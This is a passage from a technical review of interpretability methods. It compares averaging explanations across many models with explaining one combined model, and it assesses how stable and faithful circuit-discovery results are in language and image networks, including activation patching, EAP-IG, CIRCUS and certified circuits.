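The strict rule beat the average in two cases but lost in the third, where some of its heatmaps were probably blank. With dropout, the average was no better than a single network, and with the Laplace approximation it was only slightly better.

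The strict rule covered the digit poorly in all three cases. The average did better, but it ranked digit pixels above background pixels no better than chance (AUC about 0.5). Only the lenient 95th percentile ranked them well. The strict rule is therefore a good choice for keeping false pixels few when the sampled networks come from separate training runs, but neither it nor the average is a good choice for finding the whole digit.

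### Voting by image classifiers

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, used much larger and more varied groups of networks. One group had 81 networks trained on ImageNet, and another had 85 fine-tuned to recognise bird species. They explained every network's prediction for each image, using LIME on patches of the image and SmoothGrad on single pixels, then combined the explanations by what they call voting.

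The vote is an average of scores across networks. The SmoothGrad version rescales each network's scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes the mean at each pixel. The LIME version squares each patch's score, divides it by the overall size of that network's scores, and takes the mean. Neither version counts how many networks selected a pixel or patch, and neither applies a threshold.

The bird photographs come with hand-drawn outlines of the birds. Li and colleagues measured how well each explanation ranked bird pixels above background pixels, using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. With LIME, the committee scored 0.704 and the best single network scored 0.643. The gap was smaller with SmoothGrad, at 0.818 against 0.798. Random committees of about 15 networks did nearly as well as the full 85. LIME took about 15 seconds per image for each network, so a committee of 15 needs nearly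 four minutes.

The outline records where the bird is, so a close match with it does not show that the networks use the pixels inside it. A network might recognise a gull partly from the sea behind it, and an accurate explanation of that network would score badly. Highlighting the horse watermark in Bykov and colleagues' experiment would count as an error on this measure, even though the classifier used it.

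The averaging itself can also improve the match. If one network relies on the beak, another on the wing and a third on the tail, their average covers most of the bird, even though no single network uses all of it. To test whether the networks use the highlighted pixels, an experimenter would have to mask those pixels and see how each network's prediction changed.

Li and colleagues describe the consensus as an explanation of the data rather than of any individual model. They also note that each of their photographs contains one main object. In an example with several objects, the consensus only partly matched the outlines.

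### One combined model

An analyst who has trained many models can average their predictions and explain the combination as a single model. The attribution method determines whether this gives a different result from averaging the separate explanations.

For gradients and integrated gradients, Bykov and colleagues prove that the two are the same. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The summing and scaling in integrated gradients do not change this. In symbols, if T is the attribution method and f₁ to f_B are the models,

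T[(f₁ + … + f_B)/B] = (T[f₁] + … + T[f_B])/B

whenever T is linear and does not depend on the models' weights in any other way. The result also covers the simplest version of LRP in networks built from standard rectified linear units. It has a practical use, because an analyst can explain a combined model by processing one network at a time, without holding them all in memory.

SHAP is linear too, since SHAP values are weighted sums of model outputs. DASH, the method from Caraker and colleagues, averages SHAP values across models. If every model uses the same background data, the result equals the SHAP values of a single model that averages their outputs.

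The equality fails if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging, rescales each network's heatmap separately as Li and colleagues did, or turns each explanation into a top-k list. The output being explained must also be the output being averaged. Averaging the gradients of the networks' raw scores explains a model that averages raw scores, not one that averages probabilities.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) studies nonlinear importance measures. Its main example is leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance, which is the difference in expected loss between a model trained with a feature and one trained without it.

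Every trained model has a higher expected loss than the best possible model, and the difference is its excess risk. Paillard and colleagues show that

estimated importance − true importance = (excess risk without the feature) − (excess risk with it) + sampling noise,

where the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. The excess risk of a flexible model often shrinks more slowly than this, so it becomes the main source of error.

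Averaging the importance scores of many models can reduce the noise but leaves the excess risk at the models' average, whereas averaging their predictions reduces the excess risk itself. If the right answer is 10 and two models predict 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, but their average prediction is 10 and has no error. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average prediction is never greater than the average of the losses for any convex loss, such as squared error.

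A small example shows how this works alongside Bykov and colleagues' theorem. Suppose the outcome is y = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. One model has learned 3x₁ and the other x₁ + 2x₂. Their average is 2x₁ + x₂, which matches the outcome exactly. Deleting a feature's term from each model gives the models without that feature.

| Importance measure | x₁, averaged scores | x₁, combined model | x₂, averaged scores | x₂, combined model |
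|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| LOCO with squared error | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The two strategies agree on the gradient, as the theorem guarantees, but disagree on LOCO because it squares each model's errors before comparing them. Each separate model has an expected squared error of 2 with both features. Without x₂, the models become 3x₁ and x₁, each still with an error of 2, so x₂ appears to have no importance. Removing x₂ from the combined model raises its error from 0 to 1, which is the correct importance.

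Counting does no better than averaging here. x₂ has a LOCO importance of exactly zero in both models, so if a run selects only features with positive importance, its selection frequency is 0 and no threshold can recover it. The example is extreme because the two models' errors cancel completely, which rarely happens in practice.

### How much combining helps

Under Paillard and colleagues' formula for squared error, combining B models whose predictions have pairwise correlation ρ multiplies the error in LOCO importance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B, apart from sampling noise. With ten models, the factor is 0.55 if ρ = 0.5 and 0.91 if ρ = 0.9, so combining nearly identical models reduces the error only slightly.

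The formula holds only if the models with and without the feature have equally large biases and the same correlation ρ, a condition their proof omits. Combining reduces the variance of the predictions but not their bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. Jensen's inequality doesn't remove the need for this condition, because it shows that combining lowers each excess risk but doesn't limit the difference between them. If both excess risks were 0.3, they would cancel and the estimated importance would be correct apart from noise. If combining lowered one to 0.2 and the other to 0.1, the estimate would be off by 0.1. The case for combining therefore depends heavily on the experiments.

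Paillard and colleagues tested it on three standard formulas, with irrelevant features added to make 20 in total and as much noise as signal. They trained neural networks and decision trees on bootstrap samples, repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds, and estimated the true importance of each feature from 100,000 examples. With 512 training examples, LOCO on the combined network had lower error on all three formulas than the average of the separate LOCO scores, and it ranked real features above irrelevant ones more accurately. The gains were similar for SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in loss.

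In a bias-variance decomposition of the error on one of the formulas, averaged scores sometimes had lower variance but still had higher total error because of bias. An analyst who judged the two strategies by repeatability alone could therefore pick the less accurate one.

The advantage held with 100 features, 25 of them real. With TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, combining again reduced the error in the importance scores, but both strategies separated real from irrelevant features almost perfectly.

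One test used real measurements of 50 genes from 572 breast cancer patients, and the task was to identify each patient's cancer subtype. Earlier research had linked ten of the genes to the subtypes, and the experimenters shuffled the values of the other 40 across patients. With ensembles of ten models, LOCO on the combined model ranked the ten known genes higher than averaged scores did, for both neural networks and logistic regression. The shuffling made the task easier than a real search because it also removed the correlations between the known genes and the rest.

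Paillard and colleagues then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. From 2,922 proteins, they kept the 50 with the strongest linear association with body mass index and trained ten boosted-tree models with different settings on bootstrap samples. The combined model explained 62% of the variance in body mass index, compared with an average of 54% for the separate models.

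Both strategies gave high importance to well-known markers of body fat, such as leptin and FABP4. The combined model also highlighted IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, which tend to be lower in people with more fat mass. When Paillard and colleagues averaged the separate scores, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped zero.

The biology makes the two proteins plausible, but nobody knows their true importance for this prediction task. The settings may also have exaggerated the difference. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones, ranged from 0.01 to 1, so some of the ten models were probably weak. An analyst who averaged scores would normally drop weak models first, as Gyawali and colleagues did.

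### Where combining hardly matters

Combining models yields only a small gain for importance measures that change a feature's values and rerun the same model. Two such measures are permutation importance, which shuffles the feature across examples, and conditional importance, which replaces its value with a random draw that fits the example's other features. Paillard and colleagues found that combining models clearly improved the predictions but barely changed either measure's accuracy.

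The algebra for squared error shows why. Let X′ be the input after the replacement. The importance is

E[(y − f(X′))²] − E[(y − f(X))²] = 2E[y(f(X) − f(X′))] + E[f(X′)²] − E[f(X)²].

If the replacement preserves the distribution of the inputs, the last two terms cancel. The remaining term is linear in f, so averaging the scores gives the same result as explaining the combined model. This is why the shuffling row in the table above has matching values. Ordinary shuffling preserves the distribution only when the feature is independent of the others, so the two results can differ when features are correlated.

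Paillard and colleagues present their work as a correction to Donnelly and colleagues, who pool feature importance across separate models, but the two papers conflict less than this suggests. Donnelly and colleagues measured importance by shuffling, which gains little from combining models. They also wanted to know how much importance varies between good models, which a single combined model cannot show.

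Combining models also changes which model the analyst is explaining, so it does not suit an audit of a single network already in use. If an organisation switches to the combined model, the explanation applies to the model in use and will probably be more stable.

In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining networks makes their explanations more consistent. On each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in random seed. They combined separate groups of these networks and measured how often two combined models gave the same top five features, with the same signs, for the same person. On one credit dataset, using SmoothGrad, two single networks agreed for 6% of people, while two combinations of four networks agreed for 25%.

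Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Ley and colleagues also tried two ways to get extra models from each group of four. They added random noise to the trained weights, and they trained low-error paths between pairs of networks and sampled new networks from those paths. Using both methods raised agreement to 55%.

None of this measures correctness, because the real features in these datasets are unknown. In a separate experiment, Ley and colleagues kept increasing the noise on the weights. On some datasets, agreement continued to rise while the models' accuracy fell.

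### Which tests used a frequency threshold

Most of these experiments pool explanations without ever applying a threshold to a selection frequency.

| Test | What varied | How the results were combined | Frequency threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banegas-Luna and colleagues | Attribution method | Counts of top-N appearances, compared with averages | No, features ranked by count |
| Gyawali and colleagues | Network settings and training time | Average, then a knockoff filter | No |
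| Donnelly and colleagues | Data and near-best trees | Distribution of importance | No, but frequencies reported for HIV genes |
| Bykov and colleagues | Network weights | Percentiles, compared with an average | Yes, about 0.95 for the strict rule |
| Li and colleagues | Network design | Average of rescaled scores | No |
| Paillard and colleagues | Data and random seed | Averaged scores, compared with a combined model | No |
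| Ley and colleagues | Random seed | Combined model | No |

The better-tested thresholds come from stability selection. Hédou and colleagues, for example, compared several values of the threshold τ on simulated data with known features. Each run in those tests selects features from a dataset rather than explaining a trained model, so the results apply most directly to retraining.

For an accurate ranking, the evidence favours averaging scores over counting selections, and a combined model over both when the measure is LOCO or SAGE. Selection frequencies are still worth computing because an average can hide disagreement between models. A feature that scores 10 in one model and 0 in nine others has the same average as a feature that scores 1 in all ten, but their selection frequencies are 0.1 and 1.

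## Do recurring parts of a neural network matter more when tested by intervention?

Tests on simulated data compare explanations with a known formula, not with the model itself. Circuits allow a more direct test. If an edge recurs across many sampled explanations, an experimenter can replace the signal it carries and see whether the model's output changes.

The usual technique is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. Suppose the model has to choose a verb after "The book on the table". The first run uses this clean prompt and stores every component's activation. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The books on the table". The third repeats one of these runs but takes a single component's activation from the other. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary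 for the singular verb, while putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it.

Experimenters test a whole circuit's faithfulness by corrupting everything outside it, so the result depends on what counts as outside. If a circuit contains one edge from an attention head (a component that moves information between words), many studies leave all of that head's outgoing edges intact. Makou and colleagues found that this lenient test gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than a strict test that preserves only the selected edges.

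### How much circuits vary between samples

Exact patching takes two runs of the model for every edge and prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would need about 6.5 million runs. Most researchers therefore estimate the effects using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a fast method that averages gradients over steps from the corrupted prompt to the real one.

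Méloux and colleagues measured how much EAP-IG circuits change when the prompts are resampled by bootstrap. The table gives the average overlap between circuits (the Jaccard index) and the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's. In the indirect-object task, the correct completion of a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" is "Mary".

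| Model | Task | Overlap between circuits | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Naming a later year | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Indirect object | 0.39 | 66% |

Llama's most repeatable circuits, those for verb agreement, were also its least faithful. Edges can therefore recur reliably in a circuit that fails when the experimenter runs it alone. This does not mean that stability makes circuits worse, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

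Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit. Only GPT-2's verb-agreement circuit reaches it, and that circuit has a single edge. With a different version of EAP-IG, they found a 21-edge circuit that did not include this edge and had about the same error. The error measure is probably easy to satisfy on this task, since two circuits with no edges in common both satisfy it.

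They also varied the data and the method's settings together and collected 330 GPT-2 circuits for the later-year task. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits. In their ranked list, 44 edges have a selection frequency of at least 0.5, four have at least 0.8, and one has more than 0.9. A threshold of τ = 1 would leave no edges. To find out whether the frequent edges matter more, an experimenter would have to patch frequent and rare edges separately.

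Some of the variation between prompts comes from how the effect is estimated. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean, but the standard deviation often exceeded the mean when the effect was estimated with a simpler gradient method that uses only one point on the path.

EAP-IG can also make the same mistake every time. Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1, and the output is the sum of contributions from two edges. Edge A carries x³ and contributes the square of what it carries. Edge B carries x and contributes 0.8 times that. Patching A changes the output by 1, and patching B changes it by 0.8. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient along the path, so A scores

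1 × ∫₀¹ 2α³ dα = 0.5,

while B scores 0.8. The method ranks B first although A has the larger effect, and repeating it on the same input gives the same wrong order. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proves that its own score, which weights each gradient by how far the signal moves at that step, always ranks the edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions like this one. For A, it gives exactly 1.

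### Filtering edges with a bootstrap

A filter can also use the edge scores directly instead of counting selections. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a standard set of models and tasks for comparing circuit-discovery methods. A positive EAP-IG score means an edge supports the correct answer, and a negative score means it works against that answer. Across 10 samples of the data, the score's sign changed for 9.1% of edges in one model and 6.5% in another.

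To remove such edges, Nikankin and colleagues drew 10 bootstrap versions of the dataset, scored every edge on each, and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its ten scores. They kept an edge only if the interval

μ ± 1.96 × σ/√10

lay entirely above a positive cut-off or entirely below a negative one.

MIB scores the resulting circuits in two ways, both based on faithfulness, which is the circuit's response as a share of the full model's. The experimenter builds circuits of increasing size and plots their faithfulness against size. The performance score is the area under this curve, and higher is better, even where faithfulness exceeds the full model's level of 1. The distance score is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. The table shows the results on the validation data. Its last two tasks are multiple-choice question sets.

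| Model and task | Performance, unfiltered | Performance, filtered | Distance, unfiltered | Distance, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, indirect object | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
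| Gemma-2, ARC (easy) | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

Performance rose in all six cases, but the distance from the full model's behaviour worsened in four, once more than tenfold. To see how both can happen, suppose edge contributions simply add up. One edge contributes +4, another −2, and twenty weak, unstable edges +0.05 each, so the full model scores 3. For the performance score, MIB ranks edges by their signed scores. The +4 edge alone gives a faithfulness of 4/3, and dropping unreliable edges helps a search concentrate on edges like it.

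For the distance score, MIB ranks edges by absolute size, so the +4 and −2 edges enter first and give a faithfulness of 2/3. Without the filter, a larger circuit would also include the weak edges, which contribute little individually but together account for a third of the model's score, and faithfulness would reach 1. The filter removes those edges, so faithfulness stays at 2/3.

When Nikankin and colleagues also required a minimum share of positive edges, Qwen's distance on MCQA returned to its unfiltered level of 0.140. On the indirect-object task, it fell only to 0.157, about six times the unfiltered level. Having too many negative edges therefore explains some of the damage, and the missing weak edges may explain the rest.

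Performance improved less consistently on the test data. It rose in four of the six cases when Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with an exact optimisation that picks the highest-scoring connected circuit.

The interval is also much narrower than a 95% interval should be. Each of the ten scores is an average over a full-sized resample of the data, so their standard deviation σ estimates the standard error of the edge's mean score, and the usual interval would be μ ± 1.96σ. Dividing σ by √10 instead gives the uncertainty about the average of infinitely many bootstrap runs on the same dataset. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero with more runs, even though they add no new data.

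The published interval is about 3.2 times too narrow. With a cut-off of zero, an edge whose true mean effect is zero would pass more than half the time, instead of about 5%. Adding bootstrap runs makes the filter even more lenient. The experiment therefore tested a lenient filter, and the correct interval would remove more edges. If the missing weak edges caused the loss of faithfulness, a stricter filter could reduce faithfulness further.

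### A core that most circuits share

Makou and colleagues give stronger evidence in favour of recurring edges. In their task, the model has to copy from an earlier sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They obtained 75 circuits by taking three samples per condition for each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

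The circuits were found with ACDC, a slower method that patches edges one at a time and removes an edge if the model's output distribution stays within a set distance of the original. The circuits differed between bands and between samples from the same band. But in every model larger than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the complete circuits' performance. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on verb agreement.

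ACDC selects edges by intervention, so this result does not apply to filters that use gradient scores. On the copying task, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy in the models above 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%. Edges could recur in every EAP-IG run on this task and still form a circuit that recovers little of the model's accuracy.

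The shared core is nearly sufficient, but edges that ACDC found for only one band also improved performance on the other bands. This suggests that several different circuits can carry out the same behaviour.

### Agreement between pruning settings

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the analyst's settings instead of the data. It starts from an attribution graph for one prompt, such as a question about a capital city. The graph's nodes include features learned by transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate parts of the language model using few active features. Each edge's weight estimates the direct effect of one node on another.

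The full graph is too large to read, so analysts prune it with two cut-offs. A setting of (0.6, 0.95) keeps the top nodes that together account for 60% of the influence on the output, and the top edges that account for 95%. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under B settings and computes each edge's selection frequency, which is the fraction of settings the edge survives. The consensus set contains only the edges that survive every setting (τ = 1). The attribution runs only once, so the extra work adds about 5.5% to the running time.

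The settings must not be nested, because the consensus would then be the same as the circuit from the strictest setting. For example, every edge that survives node and edge cut-offs of (0.6, 0.95) also survives (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99). Parekh found that the consensus from these three settings matched the strictest circuit on all 50 prompts for the language model Gemma and all 20 for Llama. CIRCUS avoids this by crossing the cut-offs, so that (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes and many edges, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps more nodes and fewer edges. With nine crossed settings, the consensus equalled one of the individual circuits on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

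Crossing may add less than these counts suggest. If the two cut-offs worked independently, an edge would survive both (0.6, 0.99) and (0.9, 0.95) exactly when it survived (0.6, 0.95), so the consensus would match a single stricter setting that is not in the family. The consensus can differ from that setting only because removing nodes changes how the remaining edges rank.

Selection frequency also partly measures influence, because edges with higher influence survive more of the influence cut-offs. In a test with 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived just one. A convincing test of recurrence therefore has to compare parts that have similar influence but different selection frequencies.

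Parekh tried this on 20 target prompts. For each one, Parekh took activations from a source prompt with a different answer, put them into chosen nodes while the model processed the target prompt, and measured how far the output moved towards the source's answer.

| Nodes replaced | Average shift in the output | Share of the shift from all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 | 57% |
| The same number of random nodes | 6.8 | 20% |
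| The same number of nodes, matched on influence | 1.6 | 5% |
| All nodes that survived any setting | 34.2 | 100% |

The consensus nodes had a large effect, and their difference from the matched nodes is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). But the matched nodes had less effect than random ones, even though they were matched to the consensus nodes on influence. Either influence predicted little about causal effect here or the matching picked unusual nodes, so the gap between 19.4 and 1.6 doesn't cleanly measure what recurrence adds.

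It is also unclear whether the experiment tested recurrence. The appendix to *CIRCUS* reports the same average difference, 17.8, in a summary of results for three settings. The consensus in that summary has 625 edges, as does the consensus from the nested settings. If the patching used the nested settings, the "consensus" was just the strictest circuit, and the experiment showed that strict pruning keeps important nodes. Repeating the experiment with the crossed settings would resolve the question.

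The same summary gives a rank correlation of 0.29 between an edge's selection frequency and the estimated effect of removing it. The correlation is weak, though ties limit how high it could be. With three settings, the frequency can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and 73% of edges had the lowest value. If Parekh computed the correlation over all these edges, even a perfect ordering would give only about 0.77. Recurrence therefore carries some information about causal effect but ranks individual edges poorly.

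The best single setting for each prompt beat the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts, but this result counts less against the consensus. The comparison appears to use retained influence, the share of the graph's total edge weight that a circuit keeps, rather than an intervention. The consensus is a subset of every individual circuit, so if the individual circuits kept all their edges, they could never retain less influence than the consensus. The gap was also at most 0.02 on every prompt.

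The influence figures are hard to trust. According to the appendix, the consensus edges hold 78% of the influence and the edges that survived two of the three settings hold 45%. These groups do not overlap and the percentages add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. In another comparison, with five crossed settings, the consensus retained more influence than random edges on only 20 of the 50 Gemma prompts. The patching experiment has problems, but it is more informative than any of these comparisons.

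### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, combine a strict frequency threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Their main experiments look for the parts of an image classifier, ResNet-101, that recognise one class, such as "African crocodile". The features are channels, each of which responds to one visual pattern wherever it appears in the image. The method has four steps:

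1. Take 50 images of the class and delete each with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Run an ordinary circuit search on the remaining images. The default search scores each channel's relevance to the class and keeps a fixed share of the channels in each layer.
3. Repeat this with 1,000 random deletions and record how often the search selects each channel.
4. Include a channel if its selection probability is above τ = 0.95 and exclude it if the probability is below 0.05. Otherwise abstain.

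The final circuit contains only channels with an observed frequency of about 0.98 or higher. The cutoff is this high because 1,000 runs give an imprecise estimate and the test covers 3,840 channels at once.

The guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image in the set. If someone replaces one crocodile photograph, the random deletion removes that photograph with probability 0.6, and the search then runs on the same images as it would have before the edit. Otherwise, with probability 0.4, the edit could change the result in any way. The edit can therefore lower a channel's selection probability by at most 0.4, from just above 0.95 to just above 0.55.

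With r edits, the chance of deleting every affected image is p_delʳ, where p_del is the deletion probability. A channel that starts above τ stays above 0.5 as long as τ − (1 − p_delʳ) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the certified radius, rounded down to a whole number:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋.

For τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, r is 1. Raising p_del to 0.99 gives r = 59.

*Certified Circuits* claims that an included channel will still be included, under the same rule, after any r edits, but the proof shows only that the channel's selection probability stays above 0.5. In the example, a channel at 0.951 could fall to 0.551 after one edit. It would still win a majority vote, but the method would abstain and the channel would leave the circuit. The circuits were very repeatable on a fixed dataset, with an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 random seeds.

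### Accuracy of the certified circuits

To test a circuit, Anani and colleagues set every channel outside it to zero and measured how often the network still recognised images of the circuit's class. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs to search for circuits, then also tested them on other image sets, including three harder ones. The table gives the highest accuracy across all circuit sizes and the share of channels in the circuit that achieved it.

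| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels, ordinary | Channels, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Blurred images (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| Unusual poses and settings (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |

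Anani and colleagues also took a majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, keeping every channel that appeared in more than half of them. The majority-vote circuit beat the ordinary circuit, and the certified circuit beat the majority-vote circuit by a wide margin. The strict threshold therefore adds a benefit beyond that of pooling many runs.

But the accuracy measure uses only images of the circuit's own class. A network that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. An earlier version of the paper also reported accuracy on images from other classes, where the whole network scored 83%, ordinary circuits 67% and certified circuits 1%. Anani and colleagues interpreted the low score as a sign that the circuit is specific to its class. The score would also be low if the circuit labelled almost every image as that class.

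On ImageNet-A, the whole network recognises 7% of the photographs, while the certified circuit recognises 94%. An accurate explanation of the network should also fail on most of the pictures the network gets wrong. The certified channels are evidently enough to produce the class label, but the test does not show that they explain what the whole network does.

The ImageNet figures also come from the images used in the search, and ImageNet-C consists of blurred ImageNet photographs, so only the last two rows use new photographs. The gains depend heavily on the search and the network. When the search ranked channels by activation instead of relevance, ImageNet accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%. On a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

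Only an intervention can show whether the classifier uses the channels that the method leaves out. For the class "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the abstained channels respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues call these hand and wrist channels spurious, but if the classifier uses wrists to recognise watches, the channels belong in the explanation. Zeroing them in the otherwise complete network and measuring the change on photographs of watches would test this.

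### Certified circuits in a language model

The objection about accuracy applies less to the language results, because the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt. Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small. On prompts like those used in the search, certified and ordinary circuits always answered correctly, but the certified ones were smaller. They used 12.9% of all edges instead of 30% for the indirect-object task, and 1% instead of 4% (about 325 edges instead of 1,300) for the later-year task.

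On prompts with added distractions, the certified circuits were still at least as accurate. The largest improvement, from 85% to 91%, came on a harder version of the indirect-object task, where the circuits were almost equal in size. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of threshold and deletion probability and reported the most accurate one for each task and type of prompt, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

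Applying the frequency threshold left smaller sets of edges that were sufficient for these tasks, so many edges in the ordinary circuits were unnecessary. The experiment does not show that each remaining edge is necessary. It also does not compare frequent edges with rare edges that have equal EAP-IG scores, so the threshold may work largely by selecting high-scoring edges.

The largest certified radii look doubtful. They rely on a deletion probability of 0.99 with a set of 100 prompts, so a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. If empty runs selected no edges, no edge could have a selection probability above about 0.63, which is below the lowest threshold tested, 0.85. The certified edges must therefore depend on how the code handles empty runs. A larger dataset avoids the problem. In the vision experiments, a deletion probability of 0.99 worked poorly with 50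 images per class but well with 1,000.

### Certifying an effect instead of its stability

The guarantee in *Certified Circuits* covers changes to the dataset and holds for any search method. A search that always returned the same ten useless channels would receive a perfect certificate, because changing the dataset would never change its output.

Other methods provide statistical guarantees for the intervention results themselves. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) puts confidence intervals around a circuit's measured performance under interventions. The intervals remain valid even if the experimenter keeps checking the results and decides when to stop. Tests on GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuits confirmed some claims of high fidelity, but some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

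*Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses formal verification to find circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Anani and colleagues note that such verification currently works only on small networks. For larger ones, an analyst can choose candidates by selection frequency, then estimate their effects by patching on prompts the search did not use.

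## When do spurious features recur and pass the filter?

Repeating an explanation removes errors that differ between runs and preserves errors that the runs share. Let the score that run m gives a feature be

score = d + b + eₘ,

where d is how much the output really depends on the feature, b is an error common to every run, and eₘ is run m's own error. If the eₘ are independent and have mean zero, the average over many runs approaches d + b. More runs make that value more precise without showing how much of it is b.

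A frequency filter has the same limit. If b is large enough, an irrelevant feature appears on every run's list. Even an artefact that appears in half of the runs often passes at τ = 0.5.

### Errors that every run repeats

When SHAP fills in an absent feature from other rows, it can create combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, x₃ is independent of them, and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model outputs x₁, plus 6x₃ if x₁ and x₂ differ. Changing x₃ alone therefore has no effect on any real input. But SHAP also runs the model with x₁ from the explained row and x₂ from another, where the two can differ. For the input (1, 1, 1), the exact scores are 0.25 for x₁, −0.25 for x₂ and 0.5 for x₃. Every exact calculation will therefore rank x₃ first, even though it has no effect on real inputs.

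The model would use x₃ on a row where x₁ and x₂ differed, so whether x₃ is an artefact depends on which inputs matter to the analyst. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, that if two features are always equal in the data, two models can make the same prediction on every real input and still have different SHAP values.

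The baseline is another choice that explanation methods can share. Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 2, and the baseline is the feature's average value, 0.4. When the feature is absent (value 0), its score is 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input (here, the gradient at the input times the difference from the baseline) all give this score. The score is correct as a comparison with an average input, but an analyst who takes it as the effect of deleting the feature will be wrong with all three methods, because the feature is already absent.

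Features that the search method favors also recur, such as the border pixels that a tie-breaking rule produced in Carter and colleagues' work. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes a related problem in text classifiers that explain themselves. One network selects a few words from a text, and a second predicts the label from those words alone. Because the networks train together, the selection can create a correlation with the label that the dataset does not contain. For instance, the first network could learn to select a comma from positive reviews and a full stop from negative ones. The second network would then depend on the punctuation, and every explanation would include it, although it has nothing to do with why a review is positive.

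Some errors come from the attribution method itself. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests methods on models of molecules whose rules are known exactly, so any wrong answer comes from the method. In one case, integrated gradients gave more credit to a carbon atom outside the relevant pattern than to the pattern's NH₂ group. Rerunning integrated gradients with the same baseline would repeat the error.

When one language model writes every explanation, as in a system like RashomonLLM, its assumptions are also a shared source of error. If the language model is biased toward linking inactivity with customers leaving a bank, that claim may appear in most of its explanations even where the data give it little support.

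### Three methods that agree with each other

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution methods with each other and with interventions. They used GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on its layer 7 activations. The inputs were single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

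Xie and Al-Moubayed first trained two probes, which are small classifiers that predict the label from the features' activations at the end of the sentence. The linear probe was 76% accurate, and a small neural network that used 116 of the features was 74% accurate. They explained both probes with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, and averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences.

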